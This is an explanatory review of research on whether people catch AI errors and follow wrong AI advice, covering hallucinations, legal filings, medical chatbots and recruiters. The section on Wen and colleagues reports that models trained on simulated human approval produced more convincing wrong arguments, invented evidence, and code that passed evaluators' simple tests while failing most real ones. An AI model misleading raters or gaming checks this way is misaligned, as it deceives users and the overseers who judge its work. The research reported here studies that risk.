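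$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Pr(\text{correct with } p' \mid \text{correct with } p) + \Pr(\text{not correct with } p' \mid \text{not correct with } p)\bigr]$$

A model scores 1 if it gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording. It scores 0.5 if it gets every question right in half of that question's wordings, because a right answer to one wording then doesn't help predict whether it will get the next one right.

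Larger and instruction-trained models were more accurate, and instruction training also made them less sensitive to how questions were worded. But these models avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Raw models often produced text that wasn't an answer, while instruction-trained ones gave plausible wrong answers. The models were hardly more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones.

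People's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to accuracy, since all the models made more errors on harder questions. But they also made errors on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one exception was GPT-4 on science, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suspect developers' priorities explain the pattern, because training data increasingly included difficult material and human feedback penalised hedged answers.

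### What participants let through

In a separate survey, participants recruited through Prolific, mostly non-experts, looked at model outputs and marked each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The researchers were looking for a safe range of difficulty, in which wrong answers would rarely get past the user. The risk at any level of difficulty is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong and accepted}) = \Pr(\text{wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}),$$

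so a range is safe if the model hardly ever errs there or if people catch nearly all of its errors. Zhou and colleagues found this only for easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. In the other domains there was no safe range. People could tell that a question was hard but didn't reject more of the answers to it. They often accepted wrong answers to hard questions even though they could have said they were unsure, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the press release from the lead university.

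The paper plots these rates against difficulty. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all* summarised the curves as showing that people typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers. The true share may be higher, because Zhou and colleagues seem to count accepted errors as a share of all answers, not just the wrong ones. For example, if half the answers at some level of difficulty are wrong and accepted errors make up 20% of all answers, people accepted 40% of the errors.

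The published curves show that people missed many errors. They separate the judgements by domain and difficulty but not by model, so they don't show whether people missed more errors from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.

### Were the larger models less reliable?

Zhou and colleagues use "reliable" in their title to mean that a model's errors follow a pattern people can understand and adjust to. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so people didn't use them as calculators. Later ones could add 50-digit numbers but might fail at "Add 3913 and 92", which is much harder to plan around. Unpredictable errors are a problem for users, but predictability is an odd standard for choosing a model, since one that always fails would be perfectly predictable.

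On the ordinary meaning of the word, the verdict depends on the denominator. The two models below are hypothetical, with 100 responses each.

| Model | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of responses not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 60 | 30 | 75% | 33% |
| Later | 55 | 5 | 40 | 42% | 89% |

The later model gives 10 more wrong answers and 45 more right ones, so any answer it gives is much more likely to be right. But it scores far worse on the measure in the last column, which the paper uses to show that models increasingly answer when they don't know. That measure is essentially the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience and has the same weakness.

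The researchers counted irrelevant continuations as avoidance along with refusals, so much of the early models' avoidance wasn't caution. They acknowledge that instruction-trained models more often avoided a question by admitting ignorance. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, described the result in more neutral terms than the paper's title. He said that models now answer almost everything, which means "more correct, but also more incorrect answers" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024).

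### Later models and predictable errors

Zhou and colleagues later collected examples from four models released in 2024: o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" as "electroluminescence", but it answered "mummy" for "myyum", which has one fewer "m". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problems and describe them as anecdotal, so the examples don't show how common such failures were. Avoidance had nearly disappeared, but some newer models, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, left more than half of the AA-Omniscience questions unanswered.

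Moros-Daval, another co-author, is working on ways to create the missing safe range. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025) describes having a model reply "I don't know" whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%. Researchers usually judge such rules by their effect on overall accuracy. Moros-Daval also considers which questions the model declines, because users benefit most if they can count on getting either a correct answer or an "I don't know" when they ask an easy question.

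Errors that don't follow human ideas of difficulty may still follow another pattern. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which appeared in Nature in 2026, replaces the single difficulty scale with separate ratings of the abilities and knowledge a question requires, such as verbal comprehension, attention and particular kinds of knowledge. A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues combine them with a model's past results to train an *assessor*, a program that predicts whether the model will get a new question right. They report high predictive power, even for tasks and benchmarks outside the assessor's training data.

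The errors that looked haphazard in 2024 may therefore be fairly predictable. But the prediction comes from software with access to detailed test results, so it would help an ordinary user only if a developer displayed it next to the answer.

### Training on human approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters overlook certain kinds of mistakes, the first model may learn to make them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing people's judgements of two small models before and after such training.

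In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a version of DeepSeek-Coder 7B was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions.

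For the passages, the researchers tried two reward signals. One imitated human judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other came from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbot replies. For programming, they simulated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
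|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although accuracy barely changed. After task-specific training, evaluators were wrong about the passages more often than chance. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a different mix of questions.

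Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model's training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after training, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible participants.

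Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing, citing the made-up economic statistics in the model's reply. The trained model's programs were harder to read but better at passing the evaluators' own simple tests. One of these programs passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

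The training itself is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They still write in the online version, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people.

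The bugs they describe affected how the models were trained, not how people judged the outputs. The human results therefore still show that two versions of a model can be about equally accurate even though people miss one version's errors far more often. But they are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Another result from Wen and colleagues suggests that the reward was the cause. When they rewarded actual correctness instead of simulated approval, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often.

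### Which errors people notice

People notice some kinds of error much more easily than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, November 2025) inserted mistakes into a model's step-by-step reasoning about moral situations, each consisting of an image and a short text. The reasoning ended with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. Each of 800 participants saw one example and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

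An *omission* left out an important premise or step, a *contradiction* made the reasoning conflict with itself, and a *hallucination* added a detail that was in neither the image nor the text. The last column is calculated from the detection rates by treating each yes-or-no judgement as a confidence rating.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) | AUC against sound reasoning |
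|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 0.62 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 0.77 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 0.75 |

About 60% of participants who saw an omission reported no error. Some of those who reported one were probably guessing or objecting to something else, since 15.5% reported an error even when the reasoning was sound. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six models that handle images and text. Models used as checkers also often missed omissions, though they reliably caught contradictions and hallucinations.

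A missing step may be hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong, so the reader has to know what should have been there. A reader only has to compare two sentences to spot a contradiction, and could spot a hallucination here by looking back at the image. Omissions are also less clear-cut than the other two categories, since every explanation leaves something out and people can reasonably disagree about what it needed to include.

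A confident tone made participants less likely to report errors. The estimated effect would lower a 66% chance of reporting one to about 54%. But this estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the verdict and trusted the system were less likely to report an error, and took this as a sign that agreement reduces scrutiny. Causation in the other direction is at least as plausible, because people who notice an error have good reason to trust the system less. People may miss even more errors outside the experiment, where they aren't asked whether the reasoning contains a mistake.

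### Stronger models at equal difficulty

None of these experiments shows that a stronger model's errors are harder to spot when the questions are equally difficult. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty but did not separate people's judgements by model. Wen and colleagues used the same questions before and after training, but the two versions of each model were about equally accurate. Park and colleagues inserted the errors themselves and did not compare models.

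A stronger model's errors can seem harder to spot simply because a smaller share of them are on easy questions, so it matters whether a comparison holds difficulty equal. Suppose two models each answer 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and people catch 60% of errors on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, whichever model made them. The weak model gets 40 easy and 60 hard questions wrong, so people catch 42 of its 100 errors. The strong model gets 5 easy and 30 hard questions wrong, so people catch 12 of its 35 errors, or 34%. The catch rate falls from 42% to 34%, although at the same difficulty both models' errors are equally easy to spot. The strong model's users are still better off, because they accept 23 errors instead of 58.

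People can also catch a larger share of a stronger model's errors. If most of the improvement is on hard questions, as it was between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a larger share of the remaining errors will be easy to catch. For example, people would catch 49% of the errors made by a strong model that got 35 easy and 20 hard questions wrong.

A fair test would show people unedited answers to questions that both models got wrong, without revealing which model wrote each answer. The researchers would also need to check the answer key carefully, because the fewer real errors a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that will come from faulty questions. A participant who accepts one of those answers hasn't missed a real error.

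## How often people follow wrong advice

People may prefer their own answer to one they see nothing wrong with, or follow advice they doubt. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured what people do with wrong advice, each using a chatbot that the researchers knew would often be wrong.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

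In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to work alone and gave the other 238 a chatbot, GPT-4o, which they could consult on any question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short explanation.

Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. With the chatbot available, whether or not they opened it, people answered 71.0% correctly when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

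The 79.8% adoption rate overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer without help. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions. If the chatbot affected only the 53% of questions on which people opened it, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points. So people adopted about 80 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, but only about 27 of those replaced an answer that would have been right. By the same reasoning, every 100 pieces of right advice corrected about 46 answers. Overall, people with the chatbot were right about 51% of the time, slightly more often than people working alone.

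Confidence rose more than accuracy, as it did when Sun and colleagues showed people a model's answer. Participants with the chatbot were 77.0% confident on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to 26. Participants who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of a model's answer *cognitive surrender*, and they count every wrong answer that a participant took from the chat as an example. That count is too broad, because someone who wrongly works out "10 cents", opens the chat to check and gets the same answer has made a mistake but has not given up thinking. They do accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

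### What these rates imply for a more accurate model

Most people use models that are right much more than half the time. If $e$ is the model's error rate, and people follow right answers at rate $f_R$ and wrong ones at rate $f_W$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{e\,f_W}{e\,f_W + (1-e)\,f_R}.$$

If a model is right 90% of the time and people follow it at the rates from the first experiment, they accept 83.4 right answers and 8.0 wrong ones out of every 100, so 8.7% of the answers they accept are wrong. If they accepted every answer, 10% would be wrong.

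| Model accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Wrong answers rejected, per 100 | Right answers rejected, per 100 | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 8.7% |
| 70% | 23.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 27.0% |
| 50% | 39.9 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 46.3% |

With the 90% model, this filtering lowers accuracy. People reject 2 wrong answers and 6.6 right ones, so even if they replaced both wrong answers with right ones, they would finish with about 85 right answers, compared with 90 if they had accepted everything. At these rates, rejecting answers can improve accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 27% of the time.

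These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiment. People who use a model that is usually right might reject fewer answers, both right and wrong. Shaw and Nave also picked the most tempting errors, and a model's own mistakes may be easier to reject. The follow rates cover only questions on which people chose to open the chat, presumably often because they were unsure.

### Time limits, payment and feedback

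Two further experiments tested whether time pressure, or payment with immediate feedback, changes how selective people are. In the first, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the second, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket to a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The last column applies the formula above to a model with 90% accuracy.

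| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Share of accepted answers wrong, if the model is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 8.7% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 9.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 10.6% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 9.2% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 6.5% |

With 30 seconds per question, people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, although the time limit's effect on selectivity was not statistically significant. Payment and feedback together had a much clearer effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, up from 20.0%, and followed right advice slightly more often. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, but feedback may have accounted for most of the effect because it let participants discover that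 the chatbot was often wrong.

Even so, people with payment and feedback followed most of the wrong advice. They scored 64% on the one question each person answered without the chatbot, compared with 42% for the other group. Wrong advice lowered their score by 19 points from that unaided level, and the other group's by 12.

Participants in the third experiment rated their confidence after every question. They were right 74% of the time when the chatbot's advice was correct and 38% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not differ significantly between the two cases.

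### Film questions that defeated the model

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still admit ignorance when a chatbot offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, because Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the study, nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

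The researchers randomly assigned some people to work alone and gave others access to the model's advice. Those with access saw the advice only if they asked for it, except in experiment 4, the last of the five, where it appeared automatically. Some participants in experiments 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, alone | Declined, with AI | Right, alone | Right, with AI |
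|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (replication) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people working alone were right on 27.5% of all questions across experiments 2 to 4, and people with AI advice were right on 9.2%. The advice therefore replaced answers that would have been right, as well as prompting guesses from people who would otherwise have declined to answer or left the question blank.

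Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without payment, people working alone were 29.6% confident on average and right 27.6% of the time, so their average confidence nearly matched their accuracy. People with AI advice were 75.9% confident and right 10.0% of the time, overconfident by about 66 percentage points.

Participants seem to have copied most of the AI advice they saw. From experiment 1b onwards, the model's advice came from a fixed set of 18 recorded answers, three per question. Marcoccia and colleagues describe all of them as incorrect, but one gives the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* as green, which their answer key accepts. Another gives the football uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every answer would have been right on 6% to 11% of questions, and the unpaid groups with AI advice scored between 7% and 11%.

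The payment rule makes answering worthwhile only when a person's chance of being right is above 50%, so most people should have declined most questions. In experiment 2, the rule implies an average loss over the six questions of about 38 cents for people with AI advice and 7 cents for people without it.

Payment made people with AI advice more careful. Their accuracy rose by roughly 5 to 7 points in each experiment, and where they had to ask for advice, they asked slightly less often. In experiments 3 and 4, where every question included a reminder of the payment, they also declined to answer about 6 points more often. They still declined far less often than people working alone. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage people to decline mainly when they had no AI advice, but found no evidence of this.

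### Objections to the film experiments

The researchers picked questions the model would get wrong because they wanted to test whether people deferred to it without good reason. Following good advice is rational, so they argue that only bad advice could show this. Readers may object to the selection, but the researchers say they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are.

That reply is only partly convincing, because whether it is rational to follow advice depends on what people know about the adviser. Participants had little way of knowing that this model was bad at these questions. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these could reasonably expect good answers about films. The experiments show how much harm bad advice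 can do when people have no warning, but they don't show that following the model was foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right makes people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree.

The payments were also small. Six right answers could earn more than the base payment of 30 pence, but losing 10 cents matters far less than losing a client. The researchers accept that larger sums or a threat to someone's reputation might have a stronger effect. They interpret the response to payment as a sign that AI access changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability. But participants answered online, and the researchers did not record whether they looked anything up, so some of the improvement may have come from web searches.

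In an interview with IBM Think, Capraro suggested that people would follow a wrong human source less readily. He said they usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own, whereas the response to AI looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". The paper cites a 2006 review of research on advice, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view.

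That comparison is weak because much of that research asks for numerical estimates and has people make their own guess first. People can move part of the way towards an adviser's number, but someone with no idea of the answer can't move part of the way towards "a Fiat 500". A person who had forgotten the film might well accept a friend's answer too. Neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave included a group with a human adviser, so their results don't show that people defer more to AI than to other people. A direct test would show all participants the same wrong answers, telling some that the answers came from a model and others that they came from a person.

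### Invented citations in court filings

Some lawyers file wrong answers from chatbots even though they have a lot at stake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, they then gave the court copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

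People may still rely on an AI's output after being warned that it contains errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

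*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

This count can't show how often lawyers accept false citations, because the database includes only cases in which somebody failed to catch the error. A figure comparable to the 79.8% in the first chatbot experiment would also require the number of invented citations that people caught before filing, which court records don't include. The count also can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. The 2,334 cases would be about 0.2% of a million filings, or about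 0.02% of ten million.

The count is also too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts probably miss many invented citations and don't mention all the ones they find. Most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

Even the trend is uncertain. Charlotin's 2026 figures fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely attributes the decline to better models and tools, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The 2026 cases total 1,390, leaving 944 from earlier years. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases since then.

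If the decline is real, it could mean that models invent fewer citations, that lawyers check more of them, or both. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models may well do better.

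Comparing groups of users raises the same problem. In a British collection of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. People who represent themselves may use chatbots for more of their filings.

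## Whether people rely less on a system that errs more

People who miss individual errors might still notice over time that one system makes more than another. To test this, researchers have to give people systems with different error rates and compare how much they rely on each. How people find out about the errors seems to be the main factor in whether their reliance follows the error rate.

### Errors that anyone can see

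In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of their 577 participants, all US adults, watched ten attempts. For each one, they saw a sketch of the diagram someone wanted and that person's instructions, guessed whether the tool would get it right, and then saw the result. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. A summary screen then showed the percentage of errors.

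The researchers measured reliance by having participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if it came out right. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, someone who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents times the chance of success.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid | Success rate in the demonstration |
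|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

People relied less on the tool after seeing more errors, and both decreases were statistically significant. But bids fell by only 5 or 6 cents between the first group and the last. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration, bids would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions, which probably lowered all the bids because bad instructions could also spoil a diagram. That doesn't explain why the drop was so small. If everyone expected to spoil the same share of diagrams, a top bid of 27 cents would correspond to a bottom bid of 15 cents, not 21.

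A small response may be reasonable, because ten attempts are not much evidence and participants already had opinions about AI. Their bids moved about 30% of the full distance, which is how far someone would move if they gave their earlier opinion as much weight as 23 attempts.

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at easy things seems harder to predict. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 3 cents, which is as much as two extra errors lowered bids. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI may be an exception. After seeing five easy errors, they bid about 9 cents less than other participants, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

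It is relatively easy to learn a system's error rate from diagrams, because anyone can compare a diagram with the sketch and see that a box or an arrow is missing. Here the researchers also counted the errors. A wrong date or an invented court decision is harder to notice because it looks just like a correct one.

### Track records with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't learn which answers were right. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant,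 and the researchers recorded how often participants adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The rates for the third experiment exclude participants who saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. They are lower because participants had already answered the last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. When participants received feedback, the model talked two-thirds of them out of their correct answer after it had given four right answers, but only a fifth after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference in either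 experiment.

People who get no feedback could judge a system by how often it agrees with them. On two-choice questions, a person who is right with probability $h$ and a system that is right with probability $a$ agree with probability

$$ha + (1-h)(1-a),$$

provided their errors are independent. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had been right on two and wrong on two. With $h = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the formula gives one half for any value of $a$, so the perfect model and the one that was always wrong agreed with participants equally often. The researchers point out that this may have blocked one way of learning. Someone who is usually right about a subject has more to go on, so ordinary users may learn a little more than these students did.

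Participants without feedback noticed some difference in accuracy. On a seven-point scale of how often the model had been wrong, they rated the perfect model 3.0 and the other two 4.0. But this did not change how often they followed the model's advice on the last question.

These experiments compared extreme cases and used a model instructed to be as persuasive as possible, so they can't show whether people would notice the difference between error rates of 2% and 10%. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), an early study with 118 students, also found that participants gave advice more weight when earlier advice had been more accurate, but whether the current advice was correct made no significant difference.

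A fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared the model with human advisers, which the studies of wrong advice by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues did not do. People followed the model's advice 83% of the time and other participants' advice 65% of the time. But the model and the human advisers wrote their own arguments, so the gap may reflect the quality of those arguments as well as who people thought was advising them.

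### Three chatbots and ten medical scenarios

Users who don't know which model they have or how often it errs can respond only to what it writes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) studied this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache. They chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

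The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. They also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

| Group | Model alone: right action | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
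|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Usual sources | – | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

People using a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. Chatbot users chose the right action about as often as people using their usual sources, but named a relevant condition less often.

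The differences between the models had little effect on how well their users did. Without a user, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. But the published test statistics imply that each chatbot group scored within two points of the group using its usual sources, so any two chatbot groups differed by at most about four points. GPT-4o's users named slightly more relevant conditions than Command R+'s, and that difference may be real because the two intervals barely overlap.

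Information was lost at two points. First, people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in what people reported could change the advice substantially. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together can indicate bleeding around the brain. One also said that the headache had come on suddenly, and was advised to seek emergency care. GPT-4o told the other to lie down in a dark room.

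Second, people often left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

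The study gives less evidence on whether people trusted the better model more. Average confidence was lower among people who used Command R+ than in the comparison group, who used their usual sources. The other two chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the comparison group. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the comparison group to recommend language models for medical purposes, and users of the other two models were not. They may have noticed that GPT-4o was better at choosing what to do, or they may have liked its manner, but they did not choose the right action more often themselves. Models in 2026 may ask better questions, which would help with the missing symptoms, but these results don't show whether people would then choose better among the suggestions.

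### Recruiters who knew the accuracy

An older experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is the usual source for the claim that better AI makes people careless. It used prediction algorithms, not language models. Professional recruiters reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had measured adults' numeracy, so every decision had a right answer.

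Recruiters worked either unaided or with an algorithm that was 100%, 85% or 75% accurate. They knew the algorithm's approximate accuracy from their instructions and had eight practice rounds with feedback. The table covers the 32 applications after practice, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figure for each algorithm is the average for unaided recruiters plus that algorithm's estimated effect.

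| Algorithm | Recommendations followed | Recruiter's accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters clearly followed the more accurate algorithms more often, presumably because they knew how accurate each one was. Those with the 85% accurate algorithm also spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% accurate one. But they spent almost as long as recruiters with no algorithm, so the gap arose because the 75% algorithm made people work longer. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly.

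Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model of a worker who can either follow the machine or pay a cost $C$ to find the right answer. If $P$ is the probability, given the machine's signal, that a candidate is good enough, the worker makes the effort only when

$$C \le P \le 1 - C.$$

Suppose a worker dislikes the effort of checking a recommendation as much as losing 10 points of accuracy. If every recommendation is 85% likely to be right, the worker checks them all and is always right. If every recommendation is 92% likely to be right, the worker checks none and is right 92% of the time. The better machine therefore leads to worse decisions. The worker is still slightly better off, with 92 points instead of 90 (100 minus 10 for the effort), but an employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off.

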